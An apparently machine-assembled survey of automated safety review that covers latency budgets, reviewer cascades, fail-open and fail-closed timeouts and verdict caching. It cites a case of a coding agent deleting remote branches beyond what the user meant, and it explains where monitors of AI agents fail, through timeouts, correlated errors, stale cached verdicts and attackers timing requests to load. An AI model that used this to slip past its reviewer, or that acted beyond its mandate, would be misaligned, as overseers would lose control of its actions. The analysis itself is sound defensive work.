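# Latency budgets, cascades and verdict caching in automated safety review

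## What automated safety review is and why it has deadlines

Automated safety review is the use of software to decide whether to allow something such as a message, an uploaded file, a payment, or an action by an AI agent (a language model that operates a computer by issuing commands). The software is the *reviewer*, also called a monitor, a guard model or a classifier. Its decision on each case is the *verdict*, which can be to allow the case, block it, or escalate it to a person or to a reviewer that uses more compute.

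Review takes time, and somebody is usually waiting for the result. Operators therefore give the reviewer a *latency budget*, the longest time it may take before the system proceeds without its answer or gives up. A tight budget leaves little time for careful reasoning, and operators cope in three main ways. They run a reviewer that does less work on each case, put a fast reviewer in front of a slower one, or reuse an earlier verdict without a new review. All three save time, but their effect on missed harms and false alarms is harder to determine and depends a good deal on easily overlooked details, such as what the system does when no verdict arrives.

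### One command, from request to effect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of its own agents' mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one entry, in which a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched their names against a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

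With a reviewer between the agent and the server, the agent's program holds the command back and first checks it against fixed rules. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, the user's own "always allow" and "never allow" rules come first and settle most matching cases at once. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, then go through without review. Nearly everything else, including deleting branches on a server, goes to the reviewer, which is a language model. The program sends the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

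The reviewer then returns a verdict. If it allows the command, the command runs and deletes the branches. If it blocks the command, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's reviewer is a *cascade*, a sequence in which a first stage that uses little compute decides most cases and escalates the rest to a second stage that uses more. Here the first stage gives a single yes or no, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Some cascades start with a *probe*, which uses even less compute. A probe is a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already computed during normal operation.

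The verdict covers the command as it stood when the reviewer read it. The *check-to-use gap* is the time between reviewing something and using it, during which it can change. If other software rewrites the command during the gap, Claude Code can refuse to run it. But if a colleague adds a week of new work to one of the branches due to be deleted, the command's effect becomes much worse while its text stays the same, so comparing texts won't reveal the change.

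Asking users to approve every command seems to stop few dangerous ones. Claude Code used to do this by default, and users said yes 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had an outside vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked on practice material, where people have less reason to be careful than with their own code, but the gap is still very large. The testers also got worse with more prompts, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

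### Where the deadlines come from

A chatbot's deadline depends on how long its users are willing to wait. A chatbot usually *streams* its reply, showing each token (a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it. Earlier research cited in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) suggests that delays of one to two seconds preserve the flow of a conversation and that users lose attention at around ten seconds. In an experiment with a conversational virtual agent, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants favoured the version that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who saw an answer unfold on screen did not vote for it measurably more often when it took longer, and they were less inclined to ask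 another question after long waits. An operator who adds three seconds of safety review should therefore expect to lose some conversations.

*Tail latency*, the delay of the slowest cases (for example, the slowest 1%), matters more here than the average. If a reviewer takes 0.2 seconds on most messages but eight seconds on one in fifty, its average is under 0.4 seconds, which hides the long waits. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes speed benchmarks for AI systems, sets its limits at the tail for similar reasons. Its benchmark for a large Llama model requires that 99% of replies begin within six seconds. A chatbot working to such a limit would have to fit both the review of the user's message and the model's own start-up into those six seconds.

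Users of an agent working on a computer also have limited patience, but no single review has a natural deadline there. The pressure comes from the total delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely, and 720 went to a reviewer. Those 720 reviews would add twelve minutes if each took one second, and two hours if each took ten.

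Card payments are stricter, because the limit is part of a technical protocol. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue their own cards and use software to approve or decline each purchase. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* gives the business two seconds to answer. Increase, another provider, allows four seconds, including the time to fetch the details and send back the answer. A reviewer that needs 2.1 seconds is therefore fast enough for Increase but too slow for Stripe, even if the shopper would wait longer.

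The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online gives a hosting service one hour to remove an item after an authority orders it to. A live broadcast can begin, do its damage and end within an hour, and the legal deadline starts only after somebody has noticed the material and the order has arrived. A platform that wants to stop a broadcast while people are still watching therefore has to set itself a much shorter deadline.

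### Review before the effect, and review after it

*Synchronous* review finishes before the action takes effect, while *asynchronous* review runs alongside the action or afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers both modes for streamed replies and explains the tradeoff in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Synchronous mode holds back each chunk of text until the scan is complete. Asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately, scans in the background, and cuts off the rest of the reply if it finds something inappropriate, though the user may already have read the offending part.

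According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the warning from the company's own asynchronous filter arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, roughly a long paragraph of English. Holding text back instead delays the reply. At 25 tokens a second, the rate in the 2026 latency experiment, a filter that collects 50 tokens before scanning them makes the user wait two seconds before the scan begins. Holding back the whole reply also seems to irritate people, since *Worth the Wait?* found that users judged answers that appeared all at once more harshly than the same answers unfolding on screen. An operator could perhaps review the full reply first and then display it at reading speed. The paper proposes testing whether that kind of pacing prevents the harsher judgments.

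Late review makes most sense where somebody can undo the harm. For example, Anthropic lets an agent edit files inside a project without a call to the reviewer, partly because version control, the software that records every change to the code, lets a person inspect the edits later. Deleting branches from a shared server is much harder to undo, and a password sent to a stranger can't be taken back, so an asynchronous reviewer can only report such actions. Whether late review is enough for text on a screen depends on the text. An application can redact an insult a second after it appears with little harm done, but a reader may need to see dangerous instructions only once to use them.

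In synchronous review, the reviewer sometimes doesn't answer in time. A system that *fails open* then allows the action, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. Microsoft's filter for language models fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error message. A customer whose software doesn't check for that message will mistake an unfiltered answer for a filtered one. Claude Code fails closed, denying an action when its server gives no verdict. Stripe lets each business choose in its settings whether a late answer counts as an approval or a decline.

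Neither policy is right everywhere. When review is slow, failing open misses harms and failing closed raises false alarms. If a system fails closed, it helps to report timeouts separately from denials. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its reviewer of agent actions, describes a system that does this and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

### Two kinds of error

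A reviewer can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases it misses, and *recall* is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Making a reviewer stricter usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

The share of a reviewer's blocks that are mistakes depends on these rates and on the *base rate*, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. The base rate is presumably low in most of the settings above, since most payments and commands are routine. Anthropic reported that its two-stage reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 17% of dangerous ones (in a sample of only 52). Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and that ten of them are harmful, an invented base rate of 0.1%. The reviewer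 would catch about eight of the ten and block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. About five out of every six blocks would therefore be mistakes, even with a false positive rate of only 0.4%. If only one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, there would still be about 40 false alarms and at most one correct block.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on long tasks if every wrong block ended the session. Because the agent gets a reason and tries again, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. A shopper whose card is declined is worse off, and Stripe has been testing text-message challenges that let cardholders retry purchases the system would otherwise have blocked.

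### Reusing a computation and reusing a verdict

The word "cache" covers two practices in this field, and only one of them carries the safety risk that matters here. When a language model reads a text, it computes many intermediate numbers for every token. A system can store these numbers in a prompt cache, also called a KV cache (for the "keys" and "values" it holds), so that a later request beginning with the same text can skip that computation. The second stage of Anthropic's cascade reads the same input as the first, with only the final instruction changed, so it can reuse almost all of the first stage's computation. It still makes a new judgement, which is why it can overturn most of the first stage's mistaken blocks. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second lowers that to 0.4%.

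A *verdict cache* stores decisions from earlier reviews. The system compares each new case with earlier ones using a set of features called the *cache key*. If the key matches, the system applies the old verdict without a new review. Features left out of the key cannot affect the decision. An *expiry time* sets how long a verdict can be reused before the case needs a new review.

Many programmers who got tired of approving commands have unknowingly built a crude verdict cache by writing a standing rule. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". The cache key is that one word, so it leaves out what the program does, which a reviewer would want to know. The rule stays in force until the user removes it. When automated review is on, Anthropic sets aside rules this broad because they would let commands skip the reviewer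 entirely.

OpenAI goes to the other extreme when a user overrides a denial. The approval covers one retry of the exact action in the same context, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the override as evidence and can refuse again. This is very safe but saves no review time. A useful verdict cache has to fall between the two extremes, and requiring an exact text match is less of a safeguard than it looks. If a user approves the branch-deleting command today and the system stores the approval under the command's wording, the same command will pass next month, when its pattern matches different branches.

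## Theory: what stages and deadlines do to errors, cost and delay

The cascade is the easiest to analyse of the three ways to save time, because you can predict its errors, cost and average delay with a few multiplications. The same calculations also reveal problems that an average hides. For example, a cascade that takes 70 milliseconds on average might still block nothing if it has a deadline of half a second.

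### The arithmetic of two stages

In a cascade like the one Anthropic uses for its coding agent, the system blocks a case only if the first stage flags it and the second stage agrees. Call the first stage's recall r₁ and its false positive rate f₁. Call r₂ the share of true flags that the second stage keeps, and f₂ the share of false alarms that it keeps. For the cascade as a whole:

- recall = r₁ × r₂
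- false positive rate = f₁ × f₂
- average cost per case = c₁ + q × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once, and q is the share of all cases that the first stage escalates. The formula for mean delay is the same as the cost formula, with times in place of costs. When harm is rare, nearly everything the first stage flags is a false alarm, so q almost equals f₁.

Suppose a system reviews 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, costs one unit and takes 20 milliseconds. The second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, costs 50 units and takes 1,000 milliseconds. These numbers are invented.

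| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 85.5 | about 1,000 |

The cascade catches about 85 of the 100 harmful cases and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 92% of its blocks are mistakes. It escalates 5% of cases to the second stage, so the average cost per case is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, compared with 50 if every case went straight to the second stage.

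The mean delay is 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70 milliseconds, but about 95% of cases take 20 milliseconds and the other 5% take 1,020. The slowest 1% wait 20 milliseconds longer than they would without a first stage. An operator who has promised to answer 99% of cases within half a second would need a first stage that flags fewer than 1% of them, which would probably miss more harm.

Later stages cannot correct a miss by the first stage. The cascade in the example misses 14.5 harmful cases, five at the first stage and 9.5 at the second, and even a perfect second stage could catch only the 9.5. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medicine in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. If a poor first test comes back negative, the patient never gets the good second test.

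The first stage should therefore strongly favour recall. Its false alarms use some compute and add a second's wait, and the second stage corrects most of them, but nothing corrects its misses. Suppose the operator lowers the first stage's threshold until it has 99% recall and 10% false positives, and the second stage blocks the same shares of the harmful and harmless cases it receives as before. The cascade then catches 89 harmful cases and uses six units on average. It also makes about 2,000 false blocks, though the number may be lower because the first stage scored the extra cases as only mildly suspicious, and the second stage might clear more of those. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the same order in HIV testing, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one, which may be more expensive, confirms the result.

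### The face detector that set the pattern

The best-known early cascade, described by Viola and Jones (2001) in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, detected faces in photographs. A face detector has to examine a huge number of small squares, nearly all of which contain no face. The test images had 507 faces among 75 million squares, or about one in 148,000.

Viola and Jones's face detector has 38 stages and rejects a square of the image as soon as it fails one. The stages use more than 6,000 features in total, each of which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The first stage uses only two features and takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it found every face in a validation set, accepting that it would also pass 40% of the squares without a face. As a result of this design, the detector computed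 an average of ten features per square instead of 6,000, and could process 15 images a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

With this many stages, small losses add up. In the journal version, Viola and Jones calculate that ten stages with 99% recall each give about 90% recall overall. If each stage also passes 30% of the non-faces it receives, only about six in a million get through all ten. But if each stage had 95% recall, the ten together would find only 60% of the faces.

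The cascade seems to have lost very little accuracy in exchange for its speed. Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

Later stages also see harder cases, because earlier stages have already removed the easy ones. The values of r₂ and f₂ in the formulas above must therefore come from cases that the first stage flagged. A second stage that wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary traffic may wrongly block a much larger share of the harmless traffic that the first stage flagged by mistake.

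Training is also a problem because a cascade's stages need extremely high detection rates, but most learning methods minimize total errors, as Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. In the example with 100 harmful cases in a million, a reviewer that allowed everything would miss all 100 and still be 99.99% accurate.

Unlike face detection, safety review has to deal with people who write messages to get past its filters. A first stage that misses 1% of harm on a test set may therefore miss much more in use.

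### When both stages make the same mistakes

Operators often know only how each reviewer performs alone. If they multiply those rates, they assume that the reviewers err independently. Medical researchers often assume the same about tests. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that independence simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

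The correction is a covariance, which measures how much more often two results occur together than they would by chance. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formulas for two tests in series. The combined recall is the product of the two recalls plus the covariance among sick animals, and the combined false positive rate is the product of the two false positive rates plus the covariance among healthy animals.

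Suppose that the second stage's 90% and 2% in the example had come from testing it alone on a random sample. The cascade's recall would then fall in a narrow range, from 85% if the two stages' misses don't overlap at all to 90% if they overlap completely. Overlap raises recall because the second stage then misses fewer of the harmful cases that the first stage caught.

False alarms are much more sensitive to correlation between the stages' errors. If the errors are independent, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless cases, about 1,000. With a correlation of only 0.25 among harmless cases, it wrongly blocks roughly 8,600. If the first stage also flags every harmless case that the second stage would wrongly flag, the total reaches 20,000, and the first stage saves compute but prevents no false blocks.

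The result is different when the second reviewer's job is to catch what the first one missed. Fanshawe and colleagues give an example from bowel cancer screening in which a patient counts as positive if either of two repeated stool tests is positive. One test found nine of ten cancers. If the errors were independent, two tests would be expected to find 99% of cancers, but the second test missed the same patient as the first, so recall stayed at 90%. The share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 90% to 86%. With only ten cancers, the sample is very small.

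Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not prevent shared mistakes.

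More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

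None of these studies measured safety review, and their numbers don't apply to it directly. Two reviewers that can only allow or block will always agree when both are wrong, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same cases. Forecasters also share some error because unexpected events throw off all their forecasts at once. Still, models that share so many errors on law and forecasting are unlikely to make independent errors on safety.

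*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, derives the extreme case, in which the second stage repeats every mistake the first stage makes and its verdict therefore adds no information. The paper concludes that two prompts to the same model "are one detector with extra latency". That conclusion is too strong, because the second stage of Anthropic's cascade overturns most of the first stage's mistaken blocks while reading almost the same input. Time to reason appears to be enough to correct many mistakes, though probably not those caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

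### How much evidence a verdict needs

Three classical results in statistics deal with when to decide and when to gather more evidence. The oldest, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, applies when a reviewer has a fixed amount of evidence. For each case, the reviewer computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence in a harmful case divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless one. Flagging every case whose ratio exceeds a threshold gives the highest recall of any rule with the same false positive rate.

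By this standard, a cascade can't beat running both reviewers on every case and combining their scores in the best way, but it saves time and money. It loses information because a case that falls just short of the first threshold never gets a second score, which might have been high enough to flag it.

Likelihood ratios also show how quickly evidence accumulates. In the worked example, a first-stage flag is 19 times as likely for a harmful case as for a harmless one (95% against 5%). The second stage's agreement multiplies that by 45, for a combined ratio of 855. Because the odds of harm started at about one to 10,000, they end at only about one to twelve.

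The lemma does not determine how many false alarms to accept, which depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, sets its thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. This weighting can make sense even when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmless cases are far more numerous. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and one miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, a percentage point of false positives does ten times as much damage as a percentage point of misses.

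A reviewer that waits can often gather more evidence, for example by reading more of a reply as it streams. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a test for deciding when to stop. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in. It stops with one verdict when the product rises above an upper threshold, or with the other when it falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise takes another observation. For a permitted false positive rate α and miss rate β, the upper threshold is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower is approximately β/(1 − α).

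In an invented example, a warning sign appears in 75% of the passages of a harmful text and 25% of the passages of a harmless one. Each passage with the sign multiplies the ratio by three, and each passage without it divides the ratio by three. If the operator accepts 0.1% false positives and 5% misses, the thresholds are 950 and about 0.05. The test then allows a text once passages without the sign outnumber those with it by three, and blocks it once passages with the sign outnumber those without it by seven. On average, the test needs about six passages to decide on a harmless text and about 13 to decide on a harmful one. A test with a fixed number of passages would need 20 to meet the same error limits.

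In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. The proof covers only the average, and some cases can stay between the thresholds well beyond the twentieth passage. It also assumes that observations are independent, which successive passages of one text aren't.

A deadline can prevent Wald's test from reaching one of its verdicts. If the reviewer in the example had time for only six passages, it could never block a text, because a block requires a lead of seven. The reviewer could still clear harmless texts quickly, so someone looking at its average speed would not notice the problem.

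### Which cases to escalate

The third classical result, Chow's rule of 1970, applies when a reviewer may decline to decide. Suppose that a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, which is less than one half. In the two-verdict form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the reviewer blocks if the probability of harm is above 1 − c, allows if it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, the reviewer declines when the probability of harm is between 20% and 80%.

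When a stage in a cascade declines to decide, it escalates the case to the next stage. This design differs from the one in the worked example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses it, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows everything below the lower threshold, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

To compare the designs, suppose the system immediately blocks the highest-scoring flagged cases in the example, which include 60 of the 95 harmful ones and 200 of the 49,995 harmless ones. If the second stage blocks the same shares of the remaining cases as before, the cascade catches about 91 harmful cases instead of 85 and makes about 1,200 false blocks instead of 1,000. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the 35 harmful cases left for the second stage are less obvious. Both designs miss the five harmful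 cases that score below the lower threshold.

The "uncertain middle" can include cases whose probability of harm is far from 50%. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 1,000, a false block 1 and an escalation 0.05, and the second stage is always right. Escalation then minimizes expected loss for every case whose probability of harm is between 0.005% and 95%. A reviewer that escalated only cases near 50% would let through many that were worth escalating.

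Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities, and a reviewer's confidence score is only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* also advises against the rule when the scores come from data and aren't exact.

A more basic problem is that uncertainty measures only how likely the first stage is to be wrong, while escalation is worthwhile only if the second stage would do better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule, which is to escalate a case when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using the second model.

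When some errors are worse than others, the same reasoning applies to losses. The value of escalating is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss after the second verdict, and it has to exceed the cost of the extra review. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 20 and a false block a loss of 1. One message is equally likely to be a threat or a private joke, and the second reviewer has no more context than the first. Escalating it is worth nothing, even though uncertainty is at its maximum. Another message has only a 2% chance of being harmful, but the second reviewer can tell for certain whether it is. Allowing it now carries an expected loss of 0.4, which escalation would eliminate. A rule based on uncertainty would escalate the first message rather than the second, even though only the second benefits from another review.

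Confidence is sometimes good enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it gives the best possible ordering if the second model is equally reliable on every case, as a nearly perfect one would be. They also identify conditions in which it can fail:

- The second model is a specialist. In one experiment it had trained mostly on pictures of dogs, and confidence-based escalation kept sending it other pictures.
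- Some of the labels are random, so that neither model can do better than chance and escalation is wasted.
- The cases in use differ from those in training, which makes the first model's confidence misleading.

Safety review seems exposed to all of these. Second-stage reviewers are better at some kinds of harm than others, people disagree about borderline content, and attackers change their methods.

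A practical system has to predict the true difference between two models, because it can't measure that difference before running the second one. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the first model's output. Under the conditions above, the network did better than confidence, but it could overfit, learning quirks of its training data that didn't hold for new cases.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety monitoring. Its first stage is a probe that looks for high-stakes conversations. A second probe predicts how much the expensive model would raise or lower the probability given to the correct answer.

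Two of their cases show how escalating by uncertainty can fail. In one, the first probe correctly scored a routine wrist-scan report as low-stakes. The report was still among the 24 most uncertain of 128 cases, so a rule that escalated the most uncertain fifth sent it to the large model, which misclassified it. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe misclassified the request with high confidence. It ranked 100th for uncertainty, so the rule didn't escalate it, although the large model would have classified it correctly. The second probe made the better escalation choice in both cases.

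More escalation can therefore make a cascade less accurate as well as slower. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that escalate their least confident cases. Some were most accurate when they escalated 20–30% of cases and lost accuracy as that share grew, and one was most accurate when it escalated none.

### What deadlines add

Real delays vary, unlike the fixed stage times used so far, and the more reviews a task needs, the more likely it is to hit a slow one. If each review has a 1% chance of taking more than a second, the chance that at least one of k reviews does so is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 10% for ten reviews, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. The same formula applies to reviewers that run in parallel if the system waits for all of them. It assumes that the delays are independent. If one overloaded server causes them, slow reviews cluster together, so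 fewer tasks are delayed, but each delayed task has more slow reviews on average.

Del ​ays rise steeply as a server nears full load. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server, random arrivals and randomly varying service times, the mean time from arrival to answer is s/(1 − ρ), where s is the mean service time and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. A review that averages one second on an idle server averages two seconds at 50% load, ten at 90% and 100 at 99%. Several servers sharing a queue have shorter delays at the same load, but those delays also rise steeply near full load.

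A cascade's second stage is vulnerable because its load depends on how much the first stage flags. Suppose a single second-stage server can handle 6% of all traffic. At the 5% escalation rate in the worked example, it is about 83% busy and the mean wait is six seconds. Now suppose the first stage's false positive rate rises by less than one percentage point, perhaps because a news event has people discussing violence, and the flagged share reaches 5.7%. The server is then 95% busy and the mean wait is 20 seconds. With a ten-second deadline, timeouts would rise from 19% of escalated cases to 61% (if the server still finishes the late ones).

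The effect of timeouts on errors depends on whether the system fails open or closed. Let τ be the share of cases that time out, and assume for now that it is the same for every kind of case. If the system fails open, it lets late cases through, so recall drops from R to (1 − τ)R and false positives shrink in the same proportion. If it fails closed, it blocks every late case, so the false positive rate rises from F to F + τ(1 − F). With τ = 2%, failing open looks clearly better for the cascade in the example. It would catch about 84 harmful cases instead of 85. Failing closed would catch about 86, but it would wrongly block 21,000 harmless cases instead of 1,000.

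The timeout rate τ usually differs between kinds of case. Suppose that 1% of harmless cases time out but half of the harmful ones do. The average timeout rate in the example is then 1.005%, so an operator watching it would notice nothing, even though a system that fails open would have lost half its recall. When harm is rare, the average is almost unaffected by timeouts among harmful cases, so operators need to measure those separately, for instance by sending known harmful test cases through the live system.

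Harmful cases are likely to take longer to review. A cascade is designed to escalate most of them to slower stages, a reviewer that reasons may take longer over suspicious content, and an attacker may be able to submit them when the system is busy.

In the worked example, a 500-millisecond deadline for the whole cascade reduces recall to zero if the system fails open, even though the mean delay is only 70 milliseconds. Every escalated case times out because the second stage alone takes a second. These are only 5% of all cases, but they include all 95 harmful cases that the first stage flagged, and a system that fails open allows them all. The τ in the formula should be the share of timeouts among harmful cases that the reviewer would otherwise have caught, which is 100% here. The timeout rate among all harmful cases would understate the loss of recall, because it is only 95%. The other five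 cases finish on time because the first stage missed them.

If the system fails closed instead, it blocks all 95, along with about 50,000 harmless cases. The two-threshold design has a better fallback because it blocks the 60 most obvious harmful cases after 20 milliseconds, and those blocks stand even if the second stage is late.

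## Experiments on reviewers that must decide early or with little computation

A reviewer can meet a tight deadline by computing less or by reading less. It computes less if it is a small model or gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and it reads less if it judges a reply before the reply is complete. In experiments, computing less usually lowers scores on standard tests by a point or two. Reading less can lower them far more, unless the reviewer has been trained to handle unfinished text.

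Most of these experiments report an F1 score, which combines recall (R) with *precision* (P), the share of flagged cases that are harmful. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 100. The score depends heavily on how common harmful cases are in the test. A reviewer with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 90 if half the cases are harmful, but less than 2 if only one case in 1,000 is. F1 is therefore useful for comparing reviewers on the same test but a poor guide to false alarms in live traffic.

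### What written reasoning adds

A language model produces text one token at a time, so a reviewer that reasons in writing is slow. The reviewer in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes an argument that the message is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. This takes 0.66 seconds per message, compared with 0.07 seconds for a reviewer that gives only a verdict.

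In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia tested how much written reasoning a safety reviewer needs. They trained versions of one Llama model to write no reasoning, one sentence (about 15 tokens) or full reasoning (about 300 tokens).

| Reasoning before the verdict | Added delay | F1 on standard safety tests | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.2 | 84.5 |
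| One sentence | 35% | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Full | 171% | 84.1 | 87.8 |

On the standard tests, reasoning beyond the first sentence did not help. Longer reasoning did help with custom policies, which are rules that the reviewer receives along with each case. Some of these rules contradict the reviewer's training, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

Much of the benefit seems to come from training on reasoning rather than reasoning at review time. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When it gave verdicts without reasoning first, it scored 84.7 on the standard tests, slightly higher than the models that always reasoned. An operator whose rules rarely change could probably get similar accuracy without the delay of reasoning.

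Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, changing only whether the examples included reasoning. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning reviewer write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, so the answer was usually determined before the model started writing. An even smaller classifier that generates no text scored 82.9 with about a hundredth of the compute.

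Na offers two explanations. Either moderation doesn't need written reasoning, or the benchmarks are too easy for it to help. The custom-policy results support the second, at least in part. The Llama model also had only 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and reasoning may help larger models more.

Reasoning can make a reviewer worse at the low false positive rates that operators need. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but the study's specially trained safety reviewer flagged 15.3% of harmless cases when it reasoned. At thresholds that allowed only 1% false positives, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Among 10,000 agent actions of which ten are harmful, either version would wrongly block about 100, but the version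 without reasoning would catch four of the harmful actions and the version with reasoning only one or two.

The cause is overconfidence. As a model reasons, the probability it gives to its answer moves towards 0% or 100%, even when the answer is wrong. In one example, the probability given to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. A higher threshold can't remove mistakes that score as high as correct answers. Telling the models to flag only what they were at least 90% sure of helped, but they still did worse than with direct verdicts. Averaging the scores from both modes did better on a different task, detecting answers that their source documents don't support, but it saves no time because the system still has to wait for the reasoning.

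Reasoning can still be useful in a cascade like Anthropic's, where the second stage only has to give a better yes or no on cases the first flagged. Chegini and colleagues instead measured how well the scores rank all cases, which matters when an operator wants to set a strict threshold.

### Reasoning without writing

A model can also reason without producing text, by feeding its internal activations back into itself for a fixed number of steps. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests a reviewer that does this. With no steps, it scored 80.9 and took 236 milliseconds per message, while six steps raised the score to 83.8 and the time to 342 milliseconds. The score for no steps may be unfairly low because the reviewer was trained to use all six. GuardReasoner, a well-known reviewer that writes out its reasoning, took 4.4 seconds.

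The delays in seconds depend a good deal on the equipment. In *RealGuard* (2026), GuardReasoner at the same size took only about 0.8 seconds, while the paper's own hidden reasoning took 0.06 seconds. The two papers' speedups are much closer, at roughly 13 to 16 times, but speedups also depend on load. The reviewer in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is 133 times as fast as its written-reasoning counterpart on one message at a time, but only 23 times as fast on batches of 50.

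*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a reviewer in production that gives a one-token verdict with a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds. Nine out of ten calls finish within about 60 milliseconds. The reviewer spends most of that time reading the input, so shortening the output further would save almost nothing.

### Smaller models and open reasoning models

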